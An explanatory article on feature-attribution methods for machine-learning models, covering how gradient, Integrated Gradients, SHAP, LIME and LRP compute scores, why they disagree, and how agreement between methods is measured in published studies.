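# How to check a feature-attribution explanation: agreement between methods, tests on the model, and comparison with domain knowledge

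## What a feature attribution claims

A feature attribution is a set of scores meant to measure how much each input of a machine-learning model contributed to the model's output. The inputs, called features, are usually pixels in an image classifier, words in a spam filter, and table columns such as income, age, and years at the current address in a credit model. If a credit model turns an applicant down and the attribution gives income a large negative score, a reader will conclude that income counted against the applicant. A local attribution covers a single prediction. Analysts often average local scores to produce a global attribution, which covers a whole dataset.

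People want these scores because the models that predict best are often too complex for anyone to read. Local feature attribution is one way to explain a prediction (showing similar past cases is another), and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes it as extremely popular. The procedure that produces the scores is called an attribution method. There are many such methods, and the survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, draws on 56 papers that introduced one. Six methods are enough to show how the scores are produced and where they differ.

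### How the main methods compute a score

Write $f(x)$ for the model's output at the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. One of the oldest methods takes the gradient of the output with respect to each feature:

$$\text{Gradient}_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this to image classifiers and called the resulting picture a saliency map. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. That differs from how much the feature contributed. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give a one-feature example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the feature gets an attribution of 0, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

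Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the value of the feature:

$$\text{Input×Gradient}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The idea comes from linear models. If $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$, the product is $w_ix_i$, exactly what the feature adds to the sum. For a nonlinear function the product is only an approximation, and it implicitly uses an input of all zeros as the baseline. What zero means depends on how the analyst prepared the data. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that if the analyst has subtracted each feature's mean, a common step before training, zero stands for the average, so a feature close to its average gets a score close to zero however strongly the model responds to it.

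The input used for comparison is the baseline, written $x'$. The same word covers the value that a method puts in place of a feature it removes. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, makes the user choose the baseline openly:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from its baseline value. Software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 steps. In the flat example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole rise in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property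 known as completeness.

SHAP takes a different route to the same total. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule from 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the features. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

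The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the model's output when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of per-feature scores, only this one meets three conditions: the scores account for the full output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof takes $v$, the output for each subset of revealed features, as given, so someone still has to decide how to compute the output when some features are hidden. The simplest choice is to replace each hidden feature with its baseline value. The exact calculation needs an output for every subset, over a million of them for 20 features, so software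 usually estimates the values from a sample, although tree-based models allow a shortcut.

The remaining two methods are LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) makes many altered copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. LRP (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*) starts from a neural network's output and passes that number back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. As *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, the shares in every layer add up to the original output score. LRP scores therefore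 depend on how the network is wired as well as on the function it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different scores.

### One prediction and several correct answers

A small example shows how far the methods can diverge when there is nothing to approximate and no error anywhere. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$$

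and read it as a repair bill: 3 for each part fitted, plus 2 for every hour that each worker spends. The job at hand is $(1, 2, 1)$, one part, two hours and one worker. The bill is 7.

The gradient at this point is $(3, 2x_3, 2x_2) = (3, 2, 4)$. One more part would add 3 to the bill, one more hour would add 2, and a second worker for the same two hours would add 4.

Input×Gradient multiplies these by 1, 2 and 1 to get $(3, 4, 4)$. The scores sum to 11, but the bill is only 7, because the method counts the labour charge of 4 twice, once under hours and once under workers.

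For Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, the straight path from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,2,1)$ passes through the points $(\alpha, 2\alpha, \alpha)$, where the gradient is $(3, 2\alpha, 4\alpha)$. The average gradient along the path is $(3, 1, 2)$. Multiplying it by the distances 1, 2 and 1 gives the attributions $(3, 2, 2)$, which sum to 7, as they should.

Shapley values with the same baseline give the same attributions. The part adds 3 regardless of the order in which features are added. Hours add nothing if they come before workers, since two hours with no workers cost nothing, and 4 if they come after. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so hours get the average, 2, and by the same reasoning workers get 2.

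If the baseline is instead $(0, 1, 1)$, a minimum call-out with one worker for one hour and no parts, its bill is 2 and the scores sum to only 5. The part still accounts for 3, and the second hour accounts for 2. The number of workers is 1 in both jobs and accounts for nothing, so the Shapley values are $(3, 2, 0)$. Integrated Gradients gives the same result from this baseline.

| Method | Parts | Hours | Workers | Ranking |
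|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 4 | workers, parts, hours |
| Input×Gradient | 3 | 4 | 4 | hours and workers tied, then parts |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 2 | parts, then hours and workers tied |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 2 | parts, then hours and workers tied |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0 | parts, hours, workers |

Every row is correct, but workers rank first in one, last in another, and are tied in the rest. Many users look only at the top-k features, the k features with the largest scores (usually ignoring sign). With k = 1, a user of the gradient would see only "workers", while a user of Shapley values would see only "parts".

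LIME can belong in more than one row, depending on how much weight it gives to combinations far from the original. Suppose switching a feature off means setting it to zero, which allows eight combinations. If all eight get equal weight, the best linear fit has coefficients $(3, 2, 2)$ and a constant of −1, so it gives a bill of 6 where the model gives 7. If combinations far from the original get almost no weight, the coefficients move to $(3, 4, 4)$. Ribeiro and colleagues leave the width of this neighbourhood as a parameter, and here it determines whether parts rank first or last.

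The agreement between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also depends on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, consider $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero. Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it the entire output, $(1, 0)$. Shapley values split the output equally, $(½, ½)$, because it stays at zero until both features have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

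### The model, the data and the world

A reader can take an attribution as a description of the model, of statistical relations in the data, or of causes in the world, and the same scores may be right as one and wrong as another. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the class that the model had to predict. If a model trained on that data relies on the ID, an attribution that ranks the ID first is correct about the model. It also reflects a real correlation in the data. But it is wrong about the causes of illness, because changing a patient's ID number would not change their health.

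A causal reading needs support from outside the attribution. Sarpong and Commey list claims that they say have appeared in applied papers, including that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". They argue that no standard method supports such claims without strong assumptions about how the data arose. They also list the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its score, which fails even as a description of the model. In the repair bill, workers have a Shapley value of 2 with the zero baseline, but a second worker adds 4 to the bill.

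The distinction between model and data is harder to see, and in SHAP it depends on how $v(S)$ is defined. For example, suppose two thermometers, A and B, always agree, and a model forecasts from A alone, $f = x_A$, with readings in degrees above the average. Today both show 1. If $v(S)$ is the output with unknown readings replaced by the average, only A can change it, and the Shapley values are 1 for A and 0 for B. If $v(S)$ is instead the expected output given the known readings, knowing B is enough to expect an output of 1, because A must show the same reading. The Shapley values are then ½ for each thermometer, even though the model doesn't use B.

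Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in the second way, by conditional expectation. They then offer an optional shortcut for the computation, which is to assume that features are independent. Under that assumption, unknown readings no longer depend on known ones, so the scores are again 1 and 0. Two programs can therefore report different quantities under the name "SHAP values". Sarpong and Commey describe an ongoing dispute over which to use. By their account, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend substitution for nearly all purposes because conditioning confuses association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditioning in risk management because substitution runs the model on inputs that never occur. The right score for an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses thermometer B is 0, from substitution, while someone who wants to know whether B helps to predict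 the output should use the score from conditioning.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model's behaviour. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes it as capturing the model's true underlying decision process, and researchers have turned this idea into several competing formulas. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what informed people expect, whether or not the model works that way.

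The features a model uses can differ from those that bear on the subject, as in a text classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined. It sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which no informed person would expect. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so a model could use the word to predict the class. The count doesn't prove that the classifier did so, but it makes LIME's explanation much more credible than a list of religious words such as "God" and "faith" would have been. Readers would have accepted that list and probably learned something false about the model.

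Experts can make the same mistake. Higgs and colleagues warn that an explanation can fit a scientist's prior understanding without reflecting what the model does, and that reasonable experts may interpret the same explanation differently. Implausible scores are also hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as the insect. The map would get a lower grade if judged by how much of it falls on the butterfly, but the network may well use leaves to help it recognise cabbage butterflies.

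The direct way to measure faithfulness would be to compare the scores with the correct ones. This is nearly possible for a linear model, whose weights are visible. Once everyone accepts the average as the baseline, a feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the average. A deep network's weights are visible too, but they do not determine each feature's contribution, because features act jointly and there is no natural way to divide a joint effect between them. The labour charge of 4, for example, comes from hours and workers together. Splitting it in half is a sensible convention, but no measurement of the model could confirm it. Higgs and colleagues therefore deny that a single true explanation exists, and speak of a ground truth only for a particular family of methods.

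Even when the question is fixed, the cause of a bad result is hard to identify. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical test that would distinguish between a faulty model, a faulty attribution method, and side effects of altering the data. They therefore turned to axioms, general conditions that any acceptable method should satisfy. Axioms exclude some methods, but they are much less useful for judging a given set of scores. For the repair bill, $(7, 0, 0)$ would satisfy completeness even though it charges the whole amount to one part that costs 3.

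### Off-distribution inputs and redundant features

An off-distribution input is one unlike those the model was trained on, such as an image with most of its pixels blanked out. Attribution methods often produce such inputs, and so do many of the checks. Replacing thermometer A's reading with the average while B still shows 1 creates a pair of readings that never occurred together. This isn't a problem for the repair bill, because its formula holds for any input, including two hours and no workers. A neural network has no such guarantee, and its outputs far from its training data are extrapolations. If a tester scrambles the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and the network's score drops, the pixels may have mattered, or the score may have dropped because the network was not trained on images like the scrambled one, as Sundararajan and colleagues caution.

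Redundant features carry the same information about the target, so one can replace another. The thermometers are an extreme case; age, length of employment and account balance in a credit file are a milder and more common one. A model that reads A, a model that reads B and a model that averages the two will make identical forecasts on every real day, so they are equally accurate. Yet substitution gives them scores of $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(½, ½)$ on the day described above. Redundancy also makes it unclear what removing a feature should do. If we replace A's reading with its average in the model that depends on A, the forecast no longer follows the weather. If we train a new model without A, it will read B and forecast as well as before. Whether A was "important" depends on which of these two experiments we mean.

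### The checks and their questions

Because correct scores are unavailable for most models, an attribution needs indirect checks. Some of these checks compare the attribution with a reference explanation, which is an independently obtained set of scores or features.

- Comparing methods with one another: do different attribution methods pick out the same features for the same prediction?
- Perturbation test, in which the tester changes or removes features and leaves the model alone: does the output respond in the way the scores would lead one to expect?
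- Retraining test, in which the tester removes or keeps the top-ranked features in the data and trains a new model: how much of the information needed for the task do those features carry?
- Test with a known answer: does the method find a feature on which the model depends by construction?
- Comparison with expert knowledge: do the scores match what people who know the subject would expect?
- Comparison with physical equations: do the scores match the sensitivities or contributions that follow from the laws of the system that the model imitates?

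## Measuring agreement between attribution methods

The easiest way to check an attribution is to run a second method on the same prediction and compare the results. This requires no retraining, experts or known answer, but it does require a definition of agreement. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as disagreement. All but one said that scores are not comparable across methods, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. Instead, 21 compare the set of top features, 19 compare the direction in which each top feature pushes the prediction, and 18 compare the order of the top features. Sixteen also check the order of features they care about, such as whether salary outranks credit score in a loan decision. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers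 into six measures.

### The six measures

Take two explanations, A and B, of the same prediction. Let $T_k(A)$ be the top-k features of A, ignoring sign. Let $r_A(i)$ be the rank of feature $i$ in A and $s_A(i)$ the sign of its score. Four of the measures look only at the features that appear in both top-k sets, $C = T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)$:

$$\text{Feature agreement} = \frac{|C|}{k}$$

$$\text{Rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in C : r_A(i) = r_B(i)\}|}{k}$$

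$$\text{Sign agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in C : s_A(i) = s_B(i)\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{Signed rank agreement} = \frac{|\{i \in C : r_A(i) = r_B(i) \text{ and } s_A(i) = s_B(i)\}|}{k}$$

The other two apply to a set of $n$ features that the user chooses, which may be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient. If no features tie, and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$ within the chosen set,

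$$\text{Rank correlation} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Rank correlation runs from −1, when two explanations rank the features in opposite orders, to 1, when the orders are identical. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order. It runs from 0 to 1.

### One loan denial, two explanations

Suppose a model turns down a loan application, and two methods explain the decision. A positive score means that the feature pushed towards denial.

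| Feature | Score in A | Rank in A | Score in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.40 | 1 | −0.30 | 2 |
| Debt | +0.30 | 2 | +0.50 | 1 |
| Age | −0.20 | 3 | +0.10 | 3 |
| Tenure | +0.05 | 4 | +0.02 | 4 |

With k = 3, the top features in both explanations are income, debt and age, so feature agreement is 1. Only age has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Income and debt have matching signs but age does not, so sign agreement is 2/3. Signed rank agreement is 0 because age, the only feature with a matching rank, has opposite signs.

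Over all four features, income and debt each move by one rank and the other two keep their ranks. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so the rank correlation is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Of the six pairs of features, only income and debt change order, so pairwise rank agreement is 5/6.

An analyst could therefore report anything from complete agreement to none about the same eight numbers. The choice of k matters just as much:

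| Measure | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The right measure depends on the use. If the lender has to name a single main factor, the k = 1 column applies, and the methods disagree there. If someone is auditing the model for age discrimination, the sign of the age score matters most, and neither feature agreement nor rank correlation shows that it flipped.

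Rank agreement also penalizes near misses heavily, since swapping the features in first and second place lowers the score as much as swapping those in first and k-th place. In an appendix, Krishna and colleagues try a softer version that gives each shared feature a credit of $1 - |r_A(i) - r_B(i)|/k$ and divides the total by k. For the loan with k = 3, the softer version gives 7/9 and the strict version gives 1/3.

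### How much agreement chance would give

Two methods that ranked the features at random would still agree to some extent. Krishna and colleagues report no such baseline, but it is easy to work out. With $d$ features in all, and signs that match half the time, the averages are:

| Measure | Chance average | Loan, k = 3 of 4 | k = 5 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | $k/d$ | 0.75 | 0.71 |
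| Rank agreement | $1/d$ | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | $k/(2d)$ | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | $1/(2d)$ | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The perfect feature agreement in the loan example now looks much less impressive, because two sets of three features drawn from four must share at least two. The measure could only have been 2/3 or 1, and random rankings would give 1 a quarter of the time. The rank correlation of 0.8 is also weak evidence, because 4 of the 24 possible orders of four features would match A's order at least that well.

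### Tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues then measured agreement on four datasets, two of them tabular. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether a commercial risk program would label each defendant high or low risk. German Credit has twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The other two datasets were AG_News, which contains sentences from news articles, and a set of photographs. The models for the tabular data were logistic regression, a feed-forward neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. The text model was an LSTM (a network that reads words in sequence), and the image model was the classifier ResNet-18.

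The six attribution methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over points around the input. The four gradient-based methods can't run on tree models, so only LIME and KernelSHAP were used on those.

On COMPAS, with k = 5 of the 7 features, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement for the neural network were somewhat higher than the other four measures. These two measures also have the highest chance averages, so random rankings would have produced the same pattern. Other results are harder to explain by chance. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Input×Gradient with Integrated Gradients, for every model, measure and value of k. Methods from different pairs, such as the gradient and Integrated Gradients, disagreed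 just as consistently. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants, meaning that the two orders were closer to opposite than to identical. Rank agreement also fell as k rose. Random rankings would keep its average at 1/7 for every k, so the methods match more often at the top of the list than further down.

Rank agreement was lower on German Credit, which has twenty features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. Krishna and colleagues point out that more features allow more possible rankings, and the chance average does fall from 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with twenty. Rank correlation avoids this problem because its chance average is 0 for any number of features. When they applied it and pairwise rank agreement to neural networks on two more tables, the larger with 128 features, they saw no drastic change overall, although LIME and KernelSHAP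 correlated much less with the other methods on the 128-feature table. So the number of features seems to explain less of the disagreement than the comparison between German Credit and COMPAS suggested. The type of model may also matter, since disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression.

For news sentences, Krishna and colleagues compared the top k = 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which they call severe disagreement. Random rankings of a 44-word sentence would give about 0.02, so the methods were far from random, but a user who reads the words in order of importance would still get a different list from each method. Feature agreement was higher, at 0.61 for the gradient and Input×Gradient, compared with 0.25 expected by chance. Rank correlations with the other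 methods were about 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

The photographs gave both the highest and the lowest agreement. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of each picture, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, feature agreement of 0.95, and even signed rank agreement of 0.82. The gradient-based methods scored single pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units makes the difference. They may well be right, but the two comparisons also use different methods, and LIME and KernelSHAP are similar in that both switch segments on and off. Running the same pair of methods on both segments and pixels would separate the effect of unit size from the effect of the methods.

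Sarpong and Commey summarise the study by Krishna and colleagues as showing median rank correlations below 0.5. The study gives no such overall median, and a single number would leave out most of what it found. An agreement figure means little unless it is reported with the pair of methods, the measure, k and the number of features.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

The text model in that study was an LSTM, a type that transformers have since replaced in most language work. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared the two types. They trained a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five datasets. Two involved judging whether a film review is positive, and three involved comparing two sentences, for example to decide whether one follows from the other. They explained 500 test examples from each dataset with LIME, Integrated Gradients,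 DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input) and two approximations of SHAP (Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP).

Their measure was Kendall's tau over all the words, which is the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Without ties, this is pairwise rank agreement on a different scale:

$$\tau = 2 \times \text{pairwise rank agreement} - 1$$

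In the loan example, Kendall's tau is 2/3 and the Spearman correlation is 0.8, so values of the two coefficients are not directly comparable.

Across models and tasks, the mean tau was 0.27. It was 0.43 for the LSTM, which means about 71% of word pairs were in the same order, and 0.11 for DistilBERT, or about 55%, where chance would give 50%. These averages leave out pairs in which one method builds on the other, such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP. The gap between the models was largest for the short film-review sentences, where Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 on the LSTM and 0.05 on DistilBERT. DistilBERT was more accurate on all five datasets, so the better model did not have more consistent explanations. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both estimate SHAP values, yet their mean tau was 0.28, close to the overall mean.

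A tau near zero can exaggerate how much methods disagree. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer follow-up, shows heat maps for one review sentence on which the methods highlight roughly the same words, and nearly all of them pick out "technically", yet the average tau is 0.01. Tau counts every pair of words equally, so the order of two words that hardly matter weighs as much as the order of the top two. Comparing only the top k words would help, but Neely and colleagues note that a systematic rule for choosing k across models, tasks and datasets is difficult to find.

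Neely and colleagues criticized a practice they call "agreement as evaluation". Attention weights determine how much a network draws on each word, and researchers had been judging whether they are a good explanation by correlating them with established attribution methods. Attention correlated poorly with those methods (mean tau of 0.17), but on DistilBERT the established methods correlated even less with one another. By that standard, at most one of them could be close to the ideal explanation. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot use rank correlation to evaluate a method unless the true ranking is available.

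### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Scattered measurements on other tasks give no sign that disagreement has shrunk since then, but nobody seems to have published a like-for-like repeat of either study with current models.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, explained a credit-risk model with 17 input columns. SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their top 10 features, and tau was 0.43 with a p-value of 0.18. Pratama and Tseng conclude that the two methods agree on which features matter but not on their order. However, random top-10 lists from 17 features share 5.9 on average and share 8 or more about 5% of the time, so the overlap is better than chance but less impressive than it looks. The tau and p-value match a ranking of only the eight shared features in which 20 of the 28 pairs are in the same order. The methods therefore agree a fair amount on order too, but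 eight features are too few to rule out luck.

Agreement was similarly mixed inside a language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained small classifiers to predict a sentence's sentiment from internal features that a second network had extracted from GPT-2 Small. When the classifier was linear, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient gave identical attributions, as their formulas imply. When it was a small neural network with 116 inputs, the Spearman correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. GPT-2 Small dates from 2019, so these results are weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026.

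Averaging can hide disagreement over single predictions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP on a model that reads several channels of body signals, such as pulse. The two methods' overall rankings of the channels correlated very strongly, but within most channels their scores correlated only weakly. Someone deciding which sensors to keep could rely on either method, but a clinician looking at one moment in a recording might get a different explanation from each.

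New methods can also increase disagreement. *CID* (2025) introduced an importance measure that compares the distribution of altered inputs that would receive a positive prediction with the distribution of those that would receive a negative one. At k = 4, the new measure's feature agreement with SHAP, LIME and DiCE was lower than the agreement among those three. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out that changing the settings of a single method can produce disagreement too, as changing the baseline did for the repair bill. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the input space where explanations do agree, rather than trying to get methods to agree everywhere.

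### What practitioners do about it

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always use several methods on the same prediction and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. They recruited the interviewees through the explainable machine learning groups and mailing lists of three American companies in technology and finance. These people work with attribution tools daily, so data scientists in general may see disagreement less often, if only because they compare fewer explanations.

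A second group of 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, took part in an online study. Each saw five pairs of explanations for predictions by the COMPAS neural network and judged how far the two explanations in each pair agreed. According to the appendix, Krishna and colleagues chose for each pair of methods the defendant on whom the two had the highest rank correlation. Even so, participants said in 68% of the responses that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Their judgements also fitted the measurements, since everyone who saw the gradient next to SmoothGrad found at least some agreement and everyone who saw it next to Integrated Gradients found disagreement.

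Participants who saw a disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". Among the remaining answers, KernelSHAP was the favourite, and the most common reasons for choosing it were that SHAP suits tabular data (36%) and that participants knew it better (25%). Some participants chose by plausibility, preferring whichever explanation matched their intuition. This reason accounted for 40% of answers from academics and 26% of those from industry. Almost none of the reasons participants gave involved testing the explanation against the model.

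The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of respondents (12 of the 14 who answered this question) resolve disagreements by ad hoc rules or don't know how to resolve them. Half said they make an arbitrary choice, such as a favourite method or a well-documented software package, and 36% were unsure or left the matter unresolved. The other two people use some other metric, such as a measure of faithfulness. These answers are good evidence that experienced users can lack a procedure, but the sample is too small to estimate reliably how many do. The data are also several years old, though newer work still relies on them. *XALIGN* (2026), which proposes a visual tool for comparing explanations, cites the interviews when it argues that users lack streamlined ways to understand why methods differ.

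One participant suggested combining the two explanations. Pratama and Tseng's credit system does this automatically by rescaling the SHAP and LIME scores to a common range and averaging them. Averaging is meant to cancel out errors peculiar to one method, but it can also hide real conflicts. A plain average of the two loan explanations gives age a score of −0.05, which would suggest that age hardly mattered, although one method counted it clearly in the applicant's favor and the other counted it against them.

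## Why methods disagree, and what their agreement shows

Averaging two explanations usually gives a result closer to the truth if both estimate the same quantity with some random error. If they estimate different quantities, the average may not describe anything a user wants to know. Attribution methods differ for five main reasons: some measure sensitivity and others contribution, they use different baselines, they treat correlated features differently, their estimates contain sampling noise, and they examine the model's behaviour in different neighbourhoods of the input.

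### Sensitivity and contribution

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on 2,000 data points from a formula they had written themselves:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

$X_2$ varies around an average of 2. If the network has learned the formula, the gradient gives $X_2$ a score of about 1 at every data point, because raising $X_2$ by one always raises the output by one. Input×Gradient gives it a score equal to its value. Integrated Gradients, with the average of each feature as baseline, gives it a score equal to its value minus 2. For a data point where $X_2$ is 2, the three scores are 1, 2 and 0. None of these scores is a mistake, and more computation won't bring them closer together.

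### One temperature estimate and four baselines

Changing only the baseline can completely change an explanation. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network to estimate a year's global mean temperature from a map of that year divided into 10,512 grid cells. The maps came from 80 runs of a climate model covering 1850 to 2100. The target was the average over all runs, so the network had to detect the warming that the runs share and ignore natural variation within a single run, such as an El Niño.

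For one map of the year 2022, the network's estimate was 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this number with four baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Scores sum to | Question answered | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Why 15.4 °C and not 0 °C? | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | What made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
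| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | What made 2022 cooler than 2025? | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | What made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The zero baseline mostly shows that the tropics and subtropics are warm, which is little help to a climate scientist studying warming. The Himalayas hardly stand out on that map, but they are among the most important regions when the baseline is 1850–1880. In the comparison with 2025, that year's strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific got no large scores, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore it.

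Mamalakis and colleagues ran the full experiment with both Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by working backwards through the network. With the same baseline, the two methods gave almost identical maps. An analyst who used a zero baseline for one and an 1850–1880 baseline for the other would have mistaken the effect of the baselines for a serious disagreement between the methods. This mistake is easy to make because Input×Gradient and the usual forms of LRP have a built-in zero baseline, so the user never has to choose one.

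Mamalakis and colleagues think the problem is smaller for classifiers, where the classes already define the comparison and one uninformative baseline should be enough. That seems optimistic for a credit model, because a rejected applicant may want to be compared with the average applicant or with a typical successful one, and the two comparisons can give different reasons for the rejection.

### How much baselines explain

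Koenen and Wright go further and argue that different baselines are the main cause of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured. Their argument is easiest to see in a linear model, where a feature's contribution is

$$w_i(x_i - x'_i)$$

Changing a feature's baseline $x'_i$ adds the same constant to that feature's score for every person. Across people, the old and new scores for income still correlate perfectly. But income may move from first to last in one person's ranking, because each feature's score shifts by a different constant. Koenen and Wright found this pattern when they repeated the COMPAS comparison. For the methods that measure contributions, each feature's scores correlated strongly across defendants, even though the methods ranked the features differently for individual defendants.

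They also ran simulations with 12 features whose effects they knew, training 200 networks for each setting. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with an average baseline correlated strongly with the true effects, as did the methods based on Shapley values, but the plain gradient did not. Input×Gradient did well on linear effects and worse on nonlinear ones.

The simulations support a narrower conclusion than the one Koenen and Wright draw, because every formula they used was a sum of separate feature effects. If the model has the form $g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots$, then Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline must both give feature $i$ the score $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$. The two methods can differ only when features act jointly, as in the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and the simulations contained no joint effects. Correlation is also unaffected by constant shifts,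 so it could not detect the differences that reorder a user's top-k features. Baselines clearly explain a lot of the disagreement, but how much they explain in a network with many interactions remains open.

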